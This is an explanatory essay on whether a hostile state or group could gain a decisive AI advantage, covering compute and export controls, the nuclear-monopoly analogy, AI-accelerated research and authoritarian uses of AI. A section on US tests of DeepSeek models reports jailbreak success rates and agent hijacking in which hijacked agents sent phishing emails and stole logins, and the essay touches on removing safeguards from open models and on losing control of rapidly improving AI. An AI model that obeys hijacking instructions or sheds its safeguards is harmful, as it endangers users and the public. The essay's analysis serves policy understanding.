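# Could a hostile state or group gain a decisive advantage from AI?

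## The question, the actors and the technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a matter of national security policy, above all in the United States and China, which build the most capable systems. One fear behind that policy is that a hostile government or group could use such systems to overpower everyone else. A hostile actor is a government or group that a state expects to use AI against that state or its allies. An advantage is decisive if its holder can impose its will on all rivals and they cannot catch up.

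Anthropic (2026), a leading American developer, makes the claim plainly in *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China. The company argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and even to alter the balance of power among nations, so the United States and its allies have to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs whose chip supply it wants Washington to restrict, so its account of the danger also serves its business. The account may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

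Some people go further and believe that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage over its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat this belief as dangerous in itself because it drives an all-out race. Governments that hold it may race even if it is false.

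The claim is easier to judge in pieces. For a hostile actor to gain a decisive advantage from AI, four things have to happen:

1. It obtains frontier capability, meaning the use of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. It might build the model itself, or steal, copy, rent or download one.
2. It leads the field, or keeps close enough to the leader that the remaining gap matters little.
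3. It turns the capability into power, such as better weapons, better intelligence or a stronger economy.
4. Its rivals cannot resist. They fail to defend themselves, to retaliate and to catch up in time.

The claim fails if any step in it fails. A government that stole an excellent model would not have a decisive advantage if it had too few data centres to run it at scale. Nor would a government that owned the world's best models but faced an opponent whose nuclear submarines still worked.

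A long chain is also less likely to hold than its separate links suggest. Someone who gives each of four links a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, ends up at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, for the whole chain. Multiplying like this can mislead, though, because the links depend on each other. A developer two years ahead could probably build new weapons more easily, and would probably be harder to stop, than one two months ahead. Anyone who raises their estimate of the lead should therefore raise the later estimates too.

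Causing serious harm requires much less than gaining a decisive advantage. To shut down a hospital with AI-written malware, a criminal group needs a capable model and the skill to use it. It doesn't need a lead over anyone, and the state it attacks will survive and can retaliate.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew a similar distinction in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre, a vice president at the research institute RAND, asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Such a system might produce a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break into enemy networks so effectively that a single surprise cyberattack would be decisive. More gradually, AI might shift the balance of power as rival militaries adopt it at scale. It might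 also act as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through making a dangerous weapon. The wonder weapon is the quickest route to a decisive advantage, while the mentor could help someone kill a great many people without changing the balance of power. Mitre presented all of these as possibilities and did not estimate their likelihood.

### Who the actors are and what they lack

China is the only rival of the United States near the frontier. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, called it the "most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. China's position also does not depend on any single company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers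 in China.

China is short of compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. As of May 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. Those figures are old for this field, because global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic says Chinese labs also have less revenue and capital than American ones, but have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. China also has the other things a bid for dominance would need, including a huge economy and a large military.

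Russia, Iran and North Korea are in a weaker position, starting with their ability to develop frontier AI. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI development. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch's database in August 2026, those two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. The database covers notable models, so it could miss a secret military project, but one big enough to compete at the frontier would need to obtain a great many chips.

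A hostile state may be able to pay for a leading AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that North Korea makes at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency heists and other financial crimes, so a year's proceeds could cover the cost. But North Korea would also need thousands of advanced chips, which American law forbids anyone to send it without a licence, and engineers who know how to make the chips work together.

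These three states have capable hackers, who can do damage without the support of a frontier AI lab. Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks or respond in kind during their 12-day war in 2025. But in March 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. Help from a stronger partner could also fill some of the gaps. ThePrint (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported the same American assessment's judgement that selective cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea adds to the threat from each.

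Terrorists and criminals lack nearly everything on the list. They have no chip supply, no large data centres and no industry to turn new designs into weapons. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that al-Qa'ida has 15,000 to 28,000 members and ISIS 12,000 to 18,000, mostly involved in local wars in Africa, and judges both groups to be much weaker than at their peaks. It considers a lone attacker already living in the United States the most likely terrorist threat there. Ransomware groups, which lock victims' computers and demand payment, have moved to faster attacks on more targets.

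Criminals already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They use models that others built, and will probably continue to do so while building one remains this expensive. None of these groups could impose its will on every state in the world, but it is still unclear how much damage they could do.

### "Hostile" depends on who is judging

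Most published analysis of this subject is American and takes the American point of view for granted. The U.S. Intelligence Community writes that China and Russia, in turn, see the United States and its allies as aggressors, hostile to their interests in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. It also judges that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile defence system, because a country with good missile defences might be more willing to strike first in a crisis. This is an American account of Chinese thinking, but an intelligence service has little reason to invent grievances for its rivals.

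The two accounts differ sharply on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on Guangming Online, presents them as a way to help poorer countries by closing a global "intelligence gap". It adds that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts such models. Anthropic describes the same releases as a hazard because any state or group can remove the safeguards and use the models for attacks. Both descriptions can be true, though each source has an interest in promoting its own.

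Anthropic also wants democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A planner in Beijing who read that would have good reason to regard the United States as the hostile state and ask whether it could gain a decisive advantage from AI. The four links also apply to that case.

### Making and running a frontier model

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. The model is a neural network, made of layers of connected simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. The weights are useless at first. During training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, compare its output with the right answer (the next word in a sentence, for example) and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these steps, the network can write a program or translate a letter, though nobody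 gave it rules for either. Developers then improve it with further rounds of training, which typically take much less compute than the main run.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a model) and compute. Skilled people have to supply and combine them.

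After training, a model's weights are stored in files. To use the model, a computer loads the weights and runs each user request through the network. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but with so many users the answers add up, and Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute goes into running models. Chips therefore matter both for training a model and for using it on a large scale.

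Governments and companies can try to intervene at several points, and Sastry and colleagues explain why chips are the most attractive one. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them and inspectors can count them. Thousands running together use so much power that they are hard to hide. Very few firms can make them, and Stanford HAI found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost.

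Export controls are legal rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or users, or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls on AI chips. Its rules can also cover chips that foreign factories make with American software or machinery.

Chips are still an imperfect point of control. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models can be dangerous without needing much compute, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given capability requires. Careful work on data can have a similar effect. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (a rough measure of model size). That result may not extend to other benchmarks, but a rule based on chip counts would miss this kind of progress.

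Governments and developers can also intervene at the training stage. A large training run occupies a big data centre, so a government can demand notice of it or require a licence. The developer controls what goes into the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from the training data. Their model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering works only if the developer chooses to do it, and a government that trains a model for hostile purposes will leave the text in.

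The weights are the most valuable thing to steal. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or permission, and without paying to train it. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account. Users do find ways around these defences, but they have to keep finding new ones while the developer monitors their use.

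A developer that releases a model's weights gives up these controls. It can't recall the files, other people can remove the safeguards, and nobody monitors how the model is used on other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these problems alongside real benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. Those who wait for a free model don't fall far behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

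Anyone who gets a free copy of an AI model still needs hardware to run it. A small gang of hackers may need only one copy on rented hardware. But a state that wants to run a hundred thousand copies to design weapons or attack enemy networks needs enough chips for all of them, so a chip shortage limits what it can do even if the model is free.

In December 2026 the strongest models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, some months behind. Chinese developers might stop releasing the weights of their best models. Anthropic wrote in May that they seemed to be moving towards keeping their top models to themselves, but in July Guangming Online presented Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, as part of a new generation of open-weight models.

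## Deciding what would count as a decisive advantage

People who disagree about whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage often mean different things by the term. Some mean winning a war quickly, and others mean ruling the world permanently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

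How much superiority a decisive advantage requires depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum reference entry, points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than threatening to destroy them. Bostrom's definition doesn't say how long the superiority has to last. A developer with a three-month lead would qualify if it could disable all its competitors in that time and then keep them disabled.

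Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead this short could be enough. In *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would do the work of billions of scientists and compress decades of military research into a few years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of "mere months" might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear-armed opponents, because better sensors, tiny drones and missile defences could neutralise their weapons. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

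The Gulf War is limited evidence that a technological lead gives a decisive advantage. According to Aschenbrenner, a lead of 20 to 30 years let the coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition aimed to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

Other writers define a decisive advantage in terms of nuclear weapons. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post, calls an advantage decisive if a state can knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition, under which the holder must be able to get its way by every means of power and keep doing so indefinitely. They take it from a forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks that even a country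 that alone had powerful AI would be unlikely to meet it.

In order of difficulty, these ideas form a scale.

| Level | What the holder can do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield edge | Beat forces of similar size at far lower cost | Lopsided losses in a real war, or in exercises against a capable opponent |
| Dominance in one domain, such as cyber | Disable rivals' networks almost at will and keep its own safe | Repeated success against well-defended military networks, whose owners can neither stop the attacks nor answer them |
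| Power to disarm a rival | Destroy or disable so much of the rival's nuclear force that it could tolerate the retaliation | Continuous tracking of the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and defences that stop a realistic salvo in tests |
| Lasting supremacy | Impose its will on every rival for as long as it likes | Rivals give up things they would normally fight for, and fail to catch up over many years |

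Only lasting supremacy is fully decisive, because it leaves rivals unable to resist or catch up. The power to disarm rivals comes close, since a ruthless government could use it to stop them from ever rearming. A battlefield edge or command of cyberspace can allow enormous damage but still leave the other side able to retaliate.

Evidence is harder to get for the levels lower in the table. A battlefield edge is publicly visible in a war, but a navy that could track all of a rival's submarines would keep that secret, because the rival would otherwise change how it hid them. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak reassurance. Lasting supremacy would be certain only in hindsight. Even high benchmark scores don't establish any of these levels, because they measure a model and not what an army or intelligence service can do with it.

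Some writing on the subject assumes the top level from the start. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model in which the first state to reach AGI dominates everyone else completely. The model's nuclear version shows how much depends on that assumption. An attacker pays a cost I to launch a first strike. With probability π the strike succeeds and wins a prize worth V, and otherwise the attacker suffers damage D. It breaks even when

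πV = (1 − π)D + I.

Suppose an attacker loses 10 units of value by launching a strike that has a 90% chance of success. If failure would bring 1,000 units of damage, the prize has to be worth about 122 to justify the attack. If failure would bring 10,000, the prize has to be worth about 1,122. The fear of retaliation therefore deters even attacks that would probably succeed. In the model's AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate and waiting does not make disaster less likely, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice between racing and waiting. This follows if AGI brings total domination, but nothing in the model supports that assumption.

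### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. That was a long lead by Cold War standards. Bostrom compared six strategic technologies, including satellites and long-range missiles, and found that the leading country was roughly one to 60 months ahead of the next.

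For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures the government later declassified. A team needed about two days to assemble each one.

Readers in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued about whether the United States could have conquered the world with nuclear weapons. One suggested that it could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its stock while the Soviet Union was off balance, and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that the ruin of a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

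American military planners came closer to the second view. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic offensive, which by then involved more than 100 bombs. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender or prevent Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe.

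The monopoly did bring Washington some of what it wanted. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though it had nearly lost the war already and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. The bomb also made American promises to defend western Europe more believable. But it did not get Soviet forces out of eastern Europe or deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. It also did not persuade him to accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its bombs and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology everywhere.

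The United States never seriously tried to use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, though some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. The history therefore shows what a fairly restrained government gained from the monopoly. A more ruthless one might have gained more, but trying with 13 bombs would have been an enormous gamble.

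Espionage shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. American intelligence also misjudged the lead. In July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. A government that relies on being years ahead can misjudge its lead, and a rival's spies have good reason to encourage the mistake.

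On the scale, the US nuclear monopoly counts as clear dominance in one domain. It fell short of lasting supremacy because it ended after four years, when the Soviet Union, the main US rival, built its own bomb.

Most of the differences between AI and the atomic bomb make a lead in AI look weaker. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed uranium, reactors and years of construction, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only the chips to run it and people who know how. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. A bomb is also a weapon as soon as it is built, whereas a state with a better model still has to turn it into weapons or plans. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, but China already has models some months behind the best.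 And an attacker today would face nuclear retaliation, which nobody could have inflicted on the United States in 1946.

One difference points the other way. Atomic bombs don't help anyone to design better atomic bombs, but AI can help to build better AI.

### How a short lead could grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the strongest version of this idea the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over most of the research that improves AI. The number of human experts would then no longer limit progress, each generation of models would produce the next one faster, and the first developer to reach this stage would keep pulling further ahead. It could use that lead to develop weapons its rivals couldn't match, and then force them to shut down their AI programmes.

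Bostrom gave an example of how quickly this could happen. Suppose a project needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its closest follower had AI that did most of the work of improving itself. This modest lead is enough because so much of the progress comes at the end.

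Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But these are opinions about an unprecedented situation, and faster progress for everyone would not by itself put one country far ahead.

A simple calculation shows what the size of the lead depends on. Measure progress in months at the normal pace, meaning the pace before AI began to speed up research. If the leader starts L months ahead and moves s times as fast as a follower who keeps to the normal pace, then after t months the gap is

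L + (s − 1)t.

Some estimates put the best American models about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If a leader with that head start moves twice as fast as its rival (s = 2), the gap after a year is 8 + 12 = 20 months of normal progress.

But the follower may be able to copy the leader. If it can always match what the leader had d months earlier, the gap stops growing at s × d, the progress the leader makes in d months. With s = 2 and d = 8, that is 16 months. If the follower speeds up as much as the leader does, the gap doesn't grow at all.

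In every row below, the leader starts eight months ahead and moves at twice the normal pace. The lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.

| What the follower does | Gap after a year, in months of normal progress | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps the normal pace | 20 | 10 |
| Copies the leader after 8 months | 16 | 8 |
| Speeds up to 1.5 times the normal pace | 14 | 7 |
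| Speeds up as much as the leader | 8 | 4 |

So the outcome depends at least as much on the follower as on the leader. A lag measured in calendar months can also mislead when progress accelerates. In the table, a follower who copies after eight months still has the same lag, but the gap in capability has doubled.

The formula keeps s fixed, but under the dominance doctrine, s would rise. If the leader moved at twice the normal pace in the first year and four times in the second, a follower at the normal pace would be 56 months behind after two years, instead of 32. If research got harder faster than AI got better at it, s would fall back towards 1.

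### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on how fast the leader is improving its models comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

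Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary, reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If the leader started eight months ahead and the follower kept to the normal pace, the gap after a year would be anywhere from about 12 to 32 months.

METR's central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier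 scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. If that is right, Anthropic's lead rests partly on secrets that a spy could steal. The published data are also thinner than METR's conclusion suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from publicly released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

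METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. That supports the first part of the feedback argument. But METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic has since said, in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

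Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra speed has to come from better algorithms, which must then arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now has to multiply Anthropic's research labour about tenfold to sustain the doubled pace.

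This reasoning supports both sides. If AI already gives researchers that much help, better models may soon give them far more, and Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic shows that much of the extra labour is lost to waiting for experiments and working on harder problems. A post by Thomas Kwa and its discussion raise a related limit. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding and AI doesn't speed that half up, even instant coding can at most double their output.

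*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether a small lead in AI would be decisive. If AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels, perhaps no single step matters that much, and a state would need to be at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Supporters of racing seem to assume instead that at some level AI will overpower everyone who is even one level behind. Pushing the frontier forward may also be harder than catching up to it, especially for followers who can train on the leader's outputs or steal its weights.

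Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a very rapid acceleration could defeat its own purpose. A state that doesn't control its AI has no decisive advantage, even if its rivals lose, and a developer that rushes through several generations of models in a few months has less time to make sure it can control them.

Some earlier forecasts of a runaway lead have not yet come true. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have barely begun, so the forecast could still prove right, but at the end of 2026 open-weight developers remain only months behind the leaders.

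METR's figure covers only one American company. Chinese developers have probably sped up too, since they have capable models of their own to use in research, but they may have gained less because they have far fewer chips for running those models and testing new ideas. If they moved at 1.5 times the normal pace and the leader moved at twice the normal pace, the gap would grow from 8 months to 14 in a year. A 14-month gap is a serious disadvantage, but it is much smaller than the 20 to 30 year lead Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition had over Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons.

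## Judging what a hostile government would do with advanced AI

A government with a large lead in AI might not use it against anyone. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and never seriously tried to dominate the world with them. Many American writers expect worse of an authoritarian state, whose rulers face no free elections, independent courts or free press. Others think advanced AI would be about as dangerous in anyone's hands.

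In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic makes a full case for treating authoritarian AI as a special danger and describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has put them to work faster in its economy and army, and authoritarian governments use the best models for automated repression. Anthropic, which would profit from the first scenario, wants Washington to tighten chip controls, punish rivals that train on American models' outputs, and promote American AI abroad.

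The case combines four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap repression | Rulers need many people to watch and punish the population, and some of those people refuse. AI can do much of their work. | Rulers can repress more people at less risk to themselves. |
| Permanence | Regimes fall when insiders, soldiers or crowds turn on them. AI could detect and stop all of these early. | An authoritarian regime could last indefinitely. |
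| Coercion abroad | Some regimes already hack and threaten other countries, and few people at home can stop them. AI improves their tools. | They will coerce other countries more, and more successfully. |
| Poor safety | Secrecy hides faults in AI systems. Without a free press or independent courts, nobody can force the developer to fix them. | Their AI is more likely to cause accidents or help criminals. |

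### Repression without willing enforcers

A secret police force needs people to listen to calls and make arrests, and a ruler who faces a crowd needs soldiers willing to shoot. Sometimes these people refuse, as the KGB's Alpha unit did in August 1991 when it would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But one refusal is often not enough to stop a crackdown. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the Communist Party jailed him and used other commanders. Anthropic worries that a ruler with powerful AI would not need to find a willing general.

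The best evidence that AI already helps with repression comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China with almost three million government procurement contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras. To test whether the purchases worked, the economists looked at weather that makes protests more likely. The same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also released about 49% more software products in the following two years, so repression helped the industry grow.

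The weather comparison is clever but indirect. Places that bought more cameras may also have hired more police. The records of unrest come from news reports, so heavier censorship there could make protests seem less frequent than they were. The study also covers facial recognition in the 2010s, which is far simpler than the AI that worries Anthropic.

The Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang on a huge scale. According to leaked documents published in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *China Cables* (2019), a police data system flagged 24,412 people there as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and jailed 706 others. The software chose whom to investigate, but thousands of police officers and guards still had to carry out the investigations and detentions.

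Language models can do censorship work that used to need large teams of readers. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) describes a database of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag sensitive content. One was a complaint about corrupt police officers shaking down business owners, which a keyword filter would probably miss but a language model can recognise. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) documents AI tools in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. It also describes work on language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, partly to monitor what people say in them.

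AI has made it much cheaper to watch people, but it hasn't yet replaced the people who arrest and imprison them. Replacing those people would probably take large numbers of reliable robots or armed drones.

Democratic governments can want AI without restrictions too. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude, the company's AI, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A month earlier, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*,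 2026).

The dispute shows that a democratic government may want the same powers as an authoritarian one. But an American company could refuse in public, sue and win in one court, while a Chinese developer that refused the army would have much less protection. The American checks still depend on courts being willing to enforce them, and the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

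### Whether a regime could become permanent

Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to people close to them. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. An AI system that read every general's messages might therefore protect a ruler better than one that watched crowds.

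But the regime would still face many threats. Whoever runs the surveillance system would be well placed to organise a coup. The ruler will eventually die, and AI doesn't settle who comes next. Foreign rivals could defeat the regime or outgrow it. A permanent regime would need to be safe from every other country, and it would need AI that could replace most of its officials and would obey whoever held office. No existing system comes close to this, so the argument that a regime could become permanent depends almost entirely on what one expects of superintelligence.

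Rendall and colleagues think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, because it would be so good at coercion and manipulation. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. If AI removes the need for cooperative soldiers and officials, an elected president who wants to stay in office illegally would not need them either. A country with strong courts and a free press starts with better protection, but those institutions depend on people obeying them.

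### Coercion abroad

Chinese strategists expect AI to help their army catch up with the American one and eventually surpass it. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army is already buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. In the company's view, if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

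Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts part of this argument in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a lab to tell the government first about the flaws it finds. But the rules don't make clear which organisations they cover or how serious a flaw has to be, and Chinese researchers still contribute to public disclosures.

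There is some evidence of preparation for attacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support such attacks. Beijing routinely denies carrying out offensive cyber operations. Even if the documents are genuine, they are better evidence of capability than of a decision to strike, because armed forces rehearse many attacks they never launch.

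A government can also gain influence by selling AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Some buyers want it for surveillance. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial-recognition technology, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States.

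Ding warns against assuming that these exports turn countries authoritarian. He quotes two internet scholars, Yoo and Mueller, who note that American officials expected the internet to spread democracy, but it failed to liberate China, Russia and Iran. They doubt that Chinese technology will spread repression to governments that haven't already chosen it. The trade data fit that view fairly well, because buyers that were already repressive, or facing protests, had their own reasons to buy. But better surveillance may make protest much harder for people under those governments.

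### Secrecy, safety and loss of control

The safety argument has the most direct test results behind it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests from September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. Three of the results bear on safety and censorship:

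- **Jailbreaking**, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. With a common technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%.
- **Agent hijacking.** An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can try to take it over with malicious instructions. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey them. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
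- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. A ratio like this doesn't show how often it happened, since it would be the same for 4% against 1% as for 40% against 10%.

The gaps are large, but CAISI is hardly neutral. The US commerce secretary introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The models it tested are also more than a year old, and all the Chinese ones came from one company. Anthropic offers broader evidence, reporting that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs published any safety test results in 2025, and that none published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about such weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

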